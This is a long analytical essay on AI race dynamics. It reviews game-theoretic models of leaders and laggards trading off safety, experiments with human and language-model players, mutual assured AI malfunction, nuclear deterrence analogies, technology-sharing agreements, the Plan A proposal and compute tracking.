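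The full model has the same pattern. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard was already fairly capable, the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up. Otherwise, the laggard holds back until it has caught up. Stafford and colleagues prove this only for certain combinations of risk and speed of learning, but their numerical examples cover a wider range.

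A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful. If the leader expects its rival to gamble, it may deploy early to finish the race before the rival causes a disaster. This motive disappears if an accident harms only the state that caused it, but even then a frustrated laggard can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. In a race among three states, having one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity is fairly low or the laggards' technology is weak. When enmity is high and the laggards' technology works well, a three-way tie is safest. Between these conditions, having two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

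In this model, enmity increases risk or leaves it unchanged, while a wider gap can raise or lower it. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, but Russia might. A startup that would go bankrupt if it came second has more reason to gamble than a division of Google or Meta that is equally far behind.

An outsider could therefore make some races safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a general policy and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Helping a laggard that is very far behind could bring it just close enough to gamble.

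### How safer technology can increase risk

In this model, making a technology safer can increase the chance of a disaster. This resembles what economists call risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because their brakes have improved. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and a state that deploys a version one level below its knowledge has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The states' choices depend on the risk of deploying the most powerful version they can build.

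- **Above about 20%**, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, both use the 5% version.
- **Between about 17% and 20%**, the laggard waits until it catches up, and then both states use their most powerful version.
- **Below about 17%**, both states always use their most powerful version.

Research that lowered the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore lead states that had been taking a 5% risk, or none, to take a 16% risk. Lowering it further would make them safer, because they would already be deploying the most powerful version. When enmity is higher, states start deploying that version at a higher level of risk, so safety research is less likely to backfire. These results assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so they do not depend on the states failing to coordinate.

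The labs in Gan's model also use some of the benefit of safety research to go faster, but total risk still falls. In Stafford and colleagues' model, total risk can rise because a state chooses between distinct versions, and a small safety improvement can make it switch from one to the next. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until these would make a large difference, or work on making weaker versions safer. That advice would be hard to follow, since a researcher would need to know how close a rival was to switching. It also applies less to a developer that already sells its most capable model, because safety research can't lead that developer to switch to a more capable one.

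### What rivals know about each other

In Stafford and colleagues' model, each side can see how far along its rival is. Real competitors often have to guess, and they may race because they guess wrong. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine how such knowledge affects safety. They start from the race of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the side with the best performance (capability minus safety) always wins, and add luck, so that a side wins with probability

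1/[1 + exp(−*m* × its lead in performance)].

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A developer with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 69% of the time if *m* is 8 and 88% if *m* is 20.

Suppose two sides know that they are equally capable, and each chooses a safety level *s*. The trade-off is the one in Armstrong and colleagues' race, except that lowering safety by a small amount *ε* now raises a side's chance of winning by *mε*/4. Gain and loss balance when

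*s* = 2/(*me*),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for equal and unequal rivals, calculated from the same model with enmity at 0.5.

| Known gap in capability | *m* = 8 | *m* = 20 | Best performance always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 17% | 0% |

Learning that the gap is wide makes the race safer, because the leader can be careful without much risk of being overtaken and the laggard gains little by cutting corners. Both sides become less careful if they learn that the gap is narrow. Whether openness helps overall depends on how often each of these happens and on how decisive the race is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity at 0.9, the race is safer if both sides know each other's capabilities when *m* is below 6, and safer if each knows only its own when *m* is above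 6. Keeping both sides ignorant of even their own capabilities never makes the race more dangerous, because neither side then knows that it is weak enough to need to gamble.

The race also becomes more dangerous if the eventual loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing its own system. Each side then depends partly on its rival's precautions, so it gets less protection from its own. If neither side knows its own capability or its rival's, enmity is 0.5, and both sides affect overall safety equally, each chooses only three quarters of the safety it would choose if only the winner could cause a disaster. AI developers may be in this position, since a developer that never takes the lead could still build a system that causes serious harm.

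Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four episodes from the Cold War.

- **Wide gap, uncertain information.** In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built long-range missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.
- **Narrow gap, public information.** The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States speeded up its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later.
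- **Narrow gap, secret information.** South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990, without starting a race.
- **Wide gap, public information.** Most states that could try to build nuclear weapons have instead accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, knowing how far behind they are.

These examples are only weak evidence. The missile race and the space race involved the same two countries at the same time, so they are hardly separate cases of a wide gap and a narrow one. They also show more clearly that countries sped up than that they neglected safety. But Khrushchev's boast does illustrate how a front-runner that tries to discourage its rivals by exaggerating its lead, without proving it, may make them work harder to catch up.

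Public tests show AI developers roughly where their rivals' released models stand, and the gaps near the top are small. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this is dangerous if a small lead could decide the race, but less so if luck matters more. Developers know less about the models their rivals keep for internal use. Revealing an unreleased model far ahead of everyone else's could calm a developer's competitors, but revealing one that is only slightly better could make them hurry.

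### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a study that recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed it. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, for an expected length of nine rounds.

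Unsafe also paid more in every round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could lose everything in a setback, with a probability of

maximum risk × share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe.

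The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser never faced a setback.

These rules give players an incentive to choose Unsafe at least once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the race with only a 10% chance of a setback, and its expected score rises to about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each has an expected score of about 7.

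From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The planned comparison between 60% and 90% therefore found no effect. Before the race, each participant had shown their risk preference by choosing one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Participants who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

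Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but they decided on this analysis after seeing that their original hypotheses had failed. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% of the time when one step ahead.

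This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. It also reverses for players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, who were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In a simpler analysis, which assumes that position has the same effect regardless of a player's previous choice, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. One likely reason is that choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to choose it. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of being ahead from that existing inclination.

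The opponent's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In the same simpler analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players seem to have reacted more to their opponent's choices than to how far ahead or behind they were, though the analysis leaves most of the variation between individual choices unexplained.

### Language models as players

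Twelve researchers, including Fernández Domingos and Han, then had language models play the same game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, also extended it to races with three, four and five companies, all choosing at once without communicating. If *k* of *N* companies choose Safe, each of those earns

4/[*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)] − 1

in that round. A company that chooses Unsafe earns 1.5 times the fraction and does not pay the 1-point cost of safety. The step sizes, final prize and setback rules stay the same.

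Only two small OpenAI models played the larger races, against copies of themselves. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe. The figures by position come from races in which the models received no instructions about their attitude to risk. Players tied for the lead count as leading.

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies | Leading | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
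| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, while position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. Even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret, because adding companies changes the payoffs. When every company chooses Safe, each earns 0.33 points a round if there are three companies but loses 0.2 if there are five.

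Instructions about risk had a much larger effect than position. Pham and colleagues told models to be anywhere from very cautious to very risk-seeking, and the rate of Unsafe choices differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the two extremes, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano's pattern by position also reversed under the most risk-seeking instructions. Leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time, and players in last place chose it 50% of the time. As in the human experiment, this may be because frequent Unsafe choices had put the leaders ahead.

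In two-player races, the models differed widely from each other and from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. Players with similar averages could still behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven groups. People appeared in all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, while for GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players.

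A language model can also make plausible moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that they did not compare with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. This is a reason not to treat a model's choices as considered strategy, though the other models may not have made as many errors. The results suggest that one language model should not be used to stand in for all competitors, or for people.

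### From laboratory games to companies

A laboratory game can show that a set of incentives is enough to produce risky behaviour, even among people who are not especially fond of risk, and which rule changes make players more careful. It cannot show how much more risk a real company takes when it falls behind. The participants played for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were, and chose between options labelled "SAFE" and "UNSAFE". Companies decide over months, with boards, employees, customers and regulators who may object, and they often disagree about what is safe.

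The danger in the experiment also differs from the one in Stafford and colleagues' model. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, so a player who took a risk and still lost faced no penalty for the risk. A shared disaster would also hurt a developer that is behind, which should make it more cautious.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties some safeguards to rivals' conduct, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 ties some commitments to holding a lead. These safety policies show that both companies expect competition to affect how careful they can be, but not that either has taken more risks because it was behind.

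A clause about rivals' conduct resembles starting safely and then copying the rival, a strategy in Han and colleagues' model. In Fernández Domingos and Han's simulations, this strategy does best when the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who both follow it stay safe throughout the race, but if one chooses Unsafe by mistake, they take turns choosing Unsafe from then on. The strategy is more fragile when there are more rivals, because a single rival dropping a safeguard may be enough for a developer to drop its own.

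A commitment that applies only when a developer is ahead fits the models in which leaders have room to be careful, but it may rarely apply in a close race. Leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index typically last only weeks, which leaves little time for a long pause. Whether a developer counts as ahead could also depend on whether it measures its lead by compute, test scores or unreleased models.

If developers that are behind turned out to have worse safety practices than leaders, being behind would be only one possible explanation. Another is a lack of resources, since some safety work takes about the same amount for a small developer as for a large one. If testing a new model properly took 20,000 H100-equivalents, that would have been about 1% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 but 3% of SpaceXAI's. A third is company culture, since founders and staff may care more or less about safety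 whatever their company's position.

Comparing Meta and Anthropic would help separate the effect of resources on caution from the effects of position and culture. The two had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, and Meta had far more money, but Anthropic was further ahead in capability. If Meta were more careful, resources would be a likely explanation. If Anthropic were more careful, resources would be a less likely explanation, but the difference could come from either its better position or its culture.

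Following the same developer over time would be more informative, because its position can change within weeks while its culture usually changes slowly. If a developer regularly shortened its safety tests after a rival overtook it and lengthened them again after regaining the lead, its position would be the most likely cause. Comparing those changes with its rivals' testing times would also show whether companies, like the people in the experiment, respond more to what their competitors do than to being behind.

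## Can threats hold back a race with more than two sides?

If developers respond mainly to what their rivals do, a threat from a rival might slow them down. Deterrence means discouraging someone from acting by changing what they expect to happen if they do. In an AI race, a state could threaten to sabotage any project that is close to a dangerous lead. A leader could also persuade a rival that is behind not to race, for example by sharing discoveries with it. Writers on both ideas usually have two countries in mind, the United States and China.

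### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would stand by while a rival used superintelligence to dominate the world. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Hendrycks et al. consider MAIM likely and think governments should make it more stable.

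Rivals threaten to wreck the AI project, not to destroy the country. They could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds cutting cables, killing leading researchers, and exploding nuclear weapons high above a country to destroy its electronics. Data centres are easy targets for now because they are huge and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground.

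A state has to know what its rivals are doing before it can use the threat. The main warning sign is what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. A country that started one might leave everyone else far behind or lose control of the resulting AI. Any rival that sees the project as an imminent threat could attack it without the others' agreement.

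Delaney gives MAIM about a 25% chance of delaying American AI by at least six months. He multiplies three judgements:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence;
- a 60% chance that China would then attack and cause such a delay;
- a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney notes that the same logic applies to other pairs of rivals, and that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot compete in AI. If Russia also had a 42% chance of attacking (70% × 60%), independently of China, the chance of at least one attack would rise to 66%. But a settlement might become harder to reach. China could offer to limit its own AI in return for American restraint, while Russia has much less to offer, and an agreement with one would not stop the other.

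### Adding more parties

Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of rivals: one for two parties, three for three and ten for five. Each side of a pair has to watch the other. This is difficult because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out. Governments are also likely to judge the same progress differently, so one may see an emergency where another sees ordinary research.

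Even if every government correctly sees the danger, each may wait for another to act. An attack is expensive and invites retaliation, but stopping the project benefits all the rivals. Suppose success is worth twice the cost of an attack, and one attack is enough. With only one rival, that rival attacks. With *m* rivals that cannot agree who should do it, attacking and waiting are equally good for each one when

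(chance that a given rival waits)^(*m* − 1) = cost/benefit = 1/2.

The table shows the result. Its last column is based on a separate assumption that each rival has an independent 10% chance a year of attacking a harmless project by mistake.

| Parties in the race | Pairs of rivals | Possible attackers of one project | Chance that each attacks a dangerous project | Chance that nobody does | Chance of a mistaken attack within a year |
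|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 25% | 19% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 21% | 40% | 34% |

More parties can therefore mean more mistaken attacks and fewer deliberate ones. States are less likely to wait for each other to act if they all expect a particular state to do it, perhaps because it has the most to lose.

A third party also makes it harder to tell who attacked. If two rivals are equally likely to have done it, retaliating against one of them hits the wrong country half the time. With four equally likely suspects, the error rate rises to three in four. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state will fear sabotage whether or not it can identify the saboteur. This is a good answer about the threat itself. But they also expect states to use mild early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival cannot easily negotiate with an attacker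 it cannot identify.

When two states in a race fight, a third can benefit most. Suppose three states have 100, 80 and 60 units of compute. The second sabotages the leader, the leader retaliates, and each loses half. They now have 50 and 40 units, so the third state leads with 60. The second state therefore has a reason to hold back that it would not have in a race of two, but the third has a reason to encourage the fight. The third state might even stage an attack and let another country take the blame. Cold War strategists worried about a similar trick, which they called catalytic war.

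### Criticisms and replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI lacks the clear red lines of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is a single event, but a country can enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as one line and argue that others can stay vague. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone would recognise a national blackout, while governments could disagree for months about whether a recursion had begun. A developer with several rivals would have to stay below the lowest of several uncertain lines.

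AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility increases the risk of war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections. Their argument supports better verification, but it does not show that deterrence would work before inspections began.

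David Abecassis wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could also choose earlier red lines. An earlier line gives rivals more time to respond, but more harmless projects would cross it.

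Another criticism is that the penalty may be too small to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a country loses its project whether it stops or a rival destroys it, so it may as well continue. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100, stopping is worth 0, and the project has a 10% chance of surviving sabotage. The expected gain from continuing is 10 minus 90% of any loss an attack would cause beyond the project itself, so the threat deters only if that extra loss is more than about 11.

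Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against attack would be expensive and would slow it down. A state that refused all negotiation would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could justify stronger measures. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it does not deter a determined state, because sabotage still delays the project. This weakens the criticism, but it shifts the case for MAIM from deterring dangerous projects to repeatedly attacking them.

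MAIM also depends on projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if they became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI development in ways that rivals might see as a serious escalation. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM might build data centres in remote places, to limit deaths from an attack, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. With several rivals, this advice carries a further risk, because security loose enough for one country's spies could also let in other countries or criminals, who might steal the model.

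### Why companies cannot make the same threats

In most countries, breaking into a rival's computers or damaging its data centre is a crime, and a company that threatened to do either unless the rival stopped work could be guilty of extortion. International law also restricts the use of force by states, but no court can reliably stop a great power, and states can claim self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM on those grounds, while Rehman and colleagues call its threats "unilateral and coercive". A company that fears falling behind has no comparable right to attack a competitor.

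Companies can legally put pressure on each other by suing, hiring away staff, cutting prices or declining to renew a contract for chips. These steps may slow a competitor but will not normally end its project. A company can also ask its government to restrict a foreign rival, which turns a threat between companies into one between states.

The race involves fewer states than companies, but that does not make monitoring much easier, because China would have to follow at least five leading American developers and the United States at least six Chinese ones. Sabotaging one developer could also help its domestic competitors. A Chinese attack on OpenAI, for example, might leave Google DeepMind or Anthropic in the lead and set the American frontier back by only a few weeks.

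### Nuclear planning with three powers

For most of the nuclear age, American planners concentrated on Moscow. The New START treaty, which expired in 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and did not include China. The US Defense Department has projected that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, so American planners also have to consider fighting Russia and China at the same time.

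If *A*, *B* and *C* are the sizes of three arsenals, and each country wants to match the other two combined, then

*A* ≥ *B* + *C*

*B* ≥ *A* + *C*

*C* ≥ *A* + *B*.

Adding the three lines gives *A* + *B* + *C* ≥ 2(*A* + *B* + *C*), which is impossible unless all three have no weapons. Even two of them cannot each match their rivals' combined total unless the third has no weapons, because adding the first two lines gives *C* ≤ 0. Suppose the United States and Russia have 1,550 warheads each and China deploys 1,000. To match the other two combined, the United States needs 2,550. Russia then needs 3,550, after which the United States needs 4,550, and so on without end.

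If three powers are equal, each has only half of its rivals' combined total, and if five are equal, each has only a quarter. The same limit applies to compute. At the end of 2025 OpenAI probably had more than any other developer, but by the median estimates Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had 59% more than OpenAI.

A country can deter nuclear attack without matching its rivals' arsenals if enough of its weapons would survive a strike to do unacceptable damage in return. If it needs 100 surviving warheads for each rival and a quarter of its force would survive, it needs 400 against one rival and 800 against two. All three powers can have 800 at the same time. But each would need more if a larger rival force, or two rivals attacking together, could destroy a greater share of its weapons. Submarines and mobile launchers help because attackers have to find them first.

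Tan compares nuclear deterrence with the AI race. If a surprise attack has a probability *π* of disarming the enemy and costs *I*, while failure brings damage *D*, it is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*.

If an attack has an even chance of success, a cost of 10 and possible damage of 1,000, the attacker must expect to gain more than 1,020 from success for the attack to be worthwhile. If the possible damage is 10,000, the gain must be more than 10,020. A third nuclear power can strengthen this deterrent if it would also retaliate. An attacker with an independent even chance of disarming each of two rivals would disarm both only one time in four, so with possible damage of 1,000, the required gain rises from 1,020 to 3,040.

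Tan argues that nothing similar protects the loser of an AI race, because the winner would be too dominant to fear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently. Under MAIM, countries threaten to attack before the race is over, which is more like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than like retaliation after a nuclear strike. The threat therefore doesn't depend on matching a rival's compute, since a country with few AI chips could still damage the data centres of one with many.

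James Fearon, writing for Perry World House, doubts that even a much stronger AI would let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could not test its plan in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnected computers and other ways of delivering weapons. If he is right, losing the AI race would be less disastrous and states would have less reason to sabotage each other. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that a state might attack because it wrongly feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

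### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

Mueller also lists technology sharing among the ways to persuade a rival not to attack an AI project. A similar offer might persuade a laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager study this with a two-state model in a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not making weapons.

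In each period, either state can spend 1 to do research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. The states split the benefit of a discovery they both have, but the leader gets all the benefit of one that only it has. One discovery will eventually produce a transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser. Neither state knows in advance which discovery it will be.

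Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets tested technology free. Both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. If either breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and a benefit next period is worth 95% as much as one now. A research attempt has a 40% chance of success and causes accidents that reduce each state's payoff by 0.25 on average. One discovery in ten produces transformative AI. From then on, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4 each period.

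A laggard in this example keeps racing however far behind it is. If it makes a discovery that the leader already has, it gains half of 0.9 in every later period, which is worth about 8.6 today. A 40% chance of that is worth 3.4, while an attempt lowers its payoff by 1.25, including accidents. The laggard would still prefer to get technology for free, but the leader may not want to provide it. Withholding one discovery is worth about 8.6 to the leader. If the laggard is too far behind to win, the race that follows lowers the leader's payoff by only about 6.4, so the leader breaks the agreement.

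The agreement works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it prefers to try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Higher stakes can make an agreement easier to reach, because the leader worries about a more distant rival. When they reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leader refuses to share at any gap. If ordinary discoveries are worth much less, a distant laggard may quit even if the leader offers it nothing.

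Paying the laggard to stay out can be less reliable than sharing. The leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, so the laggard may eventually be too far behind to return, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this resumes racing earlier, and the agreement can collapse from the start. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far away. Under different conditions, payments work where sharing fails.

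### When sharing works without verification

Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret. It cannot openly use its discoveries without revealing that it has cheated, and an accident would also expose it. In some cases the laggard still gains by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. But if transformative AI is far away, or accidents are likely or very harmful, the laggard does better by accepting the leader's free technology than by cheating. The agreement then works without anyone checking the laggard's laboratories.

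In a separate version, the leader can hide its discoveries. The two states agree that the leader will share one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. The laggard can see whether it receives something but not whether the leader is holding back more. The agreement can work if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their benefits are moderate, and each has only a small chance of producing transformative AI. But a leader that makes no discoveries for a while may run out of knowledge to share. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the agreement can collapse even if both states are honest.

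Stafford and Trager remove monitoring from only one side at a time, so they do not show that sharing works when both sides can cheat in secret. They also assume that a laggard could not hide very large projects, which is plausible for AI as long as advanced models need enormous data centres.

The agreement has been compared with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without such weapons objected, and from 1967 the two powers added commitments to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty only partly supports the model, because security guarantees also helped and some research finds that civilian assistance makes a weapons programme more likely.

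The treaty covers many countries, but the model has only two players. A leader facing several laggards might need a suitable gap between itself and each of them. In the example above, it would share with a laggard two discoveries behind but not with one five behind, which would keep racing. The laggard that received the discoveries might then return to the race or pass them on. AI developers can also copy public research and train on rivals' answers without an agreement, which makes an offer to share less valuable. A leader that wants to keep laggards out of the race may therefore have to protect the discoveries it plans to trade.

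### Plan A

Governments could let laggards approach the frontier instead of keeping them out, and hold everyone to the same limit. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, sets out such a plan. It describes what the group thinks the United States and China should do. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work:

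- The United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips. Chipmakers sell only to licensed customers, under inspection by both countries.
- They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of them.
- They move the chips to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. Monitoring equipment shows each side what the other is doing. Its developers would need another one to two years to get it ready.

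Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models, but only up to a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant people and use those models to work on safety. Other countries receive access to AI, data centres and a share of the wealth, but have little say in the rules.

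Keeping several developers close to the ceiling makes cheating less attractive, because a secret project would have to overtake several rivals with models nearly as good and far more chips. If one side hid 1.5% of all chips, the rest of the world would have about 66 times as many. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would take more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. More developers would normally make a race more dangerous, but a ceiling that binds them all removes much of the reason to hurry.

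Hiding 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would mean hiding 300,000, about as many as at Colossus 1. Hiding the same share would help the country with more compute more. If the United States had ten times as much compute as China and each hid 1.5% of its own, the American hidden stock would equal 15% of China's total compute. China might therefore want stricter inspections than the United States would.

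### Objections to Plan A

The plan assumes an unusually wise American government. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges this and argues that China would have a clear reason to agree, because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The American reason is weaker. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader may make a deal because it fears that the laggard could catch up, or to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause. If those accidents are harmful enough, the leader may share however far behind the laggard is. A lag of four to seven months might be small enough to worry the American government. If the American advantage in compute grew, its interest in a deal would depend more on how much it feared a Chinese accident.

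Such an agreement may also not last. *Introducing Plan A* cites the end of New START and of the Iran nuclear agreement, which lasted barely two years. This is one reason the plan raises the ceiling instead of stopping AI for fifty years. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, so states might keep the threat of sabotage to back up inspections.

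In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argues that controlling data centres does too little because researchers may discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wants strict limits on sharing new methods. The AI Futures Project replies that the plan already slows algorithm development, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter points out that if officials from both countries knew a very efficient method, either government could secretly use it. Another proposal would limit compute much more tightly and let algorithms improve. Its author thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years.

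How long the plan can work depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, the hidden 1.5% could do after six years what the whole stock could do at the start. The estimate of more than ten years therefore holds only if algorithms improve much more slowly. With faster progress, countries that the plan treats as observers might also be able to build a dangerous system with a few thousand older chips, without US or Chinese consent.

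## Can the leader's build rate measure the whole race?

Plan A would let inspectors from both countries into the data centres. Without such an agreement, anyone estimating how fast AI developers are building has to rely on photographs, permits, sales figures and company statements, which cover some developers much better than others. The task would be much simpler if the leader's build rate alone were enough to measure the speed of the whole race.

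### The case for watching the leader

Very large construction projects are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes sites that cover tens to hundreds of football fields, and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre would take up almost as much land as Manhattan. OpenAI, probably the leader in compute at the end of 2025, has also disclosed its capacity in gigawatts for several years running, which no other leading developer has done, according to Epoch AI.

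The leader's chip stock also limits how large a training run anyone can attempt, unless several developers pool their chips. If that stock grows slowly, so does the largest possible run.

Rivals may also base their plans on the leader's. In Richardson's arms-race equations, a leader that builds quickly makes the others build faster, so its rate would be a fair guide to theirs. There is little evidence that AI developers behave this way. OpenAI's memo to investors compared its own build-up with Anthropic's, which shows that the leader was tracking a rival behind it. According to Tangermann, Anthropic responded that it was making its largest compute commitment so far to keep pace with "unprecedented growth", presumably in its own business.

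However, it is not always clear which developer to watch. A dated list from Epoch AI shows that the title of largest AI data centre passed from one site to another seven times between August 2024 and May 2026, among sites belonging to Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But SpaceXAI had only the fifth-largest compute stock at the end of 2025, and it has agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

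The build rate also depends on the unit of measurement. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months in computing power (about 230% growth a year) but every ten months in electrical power (about 130% a year).

### A race among three developers

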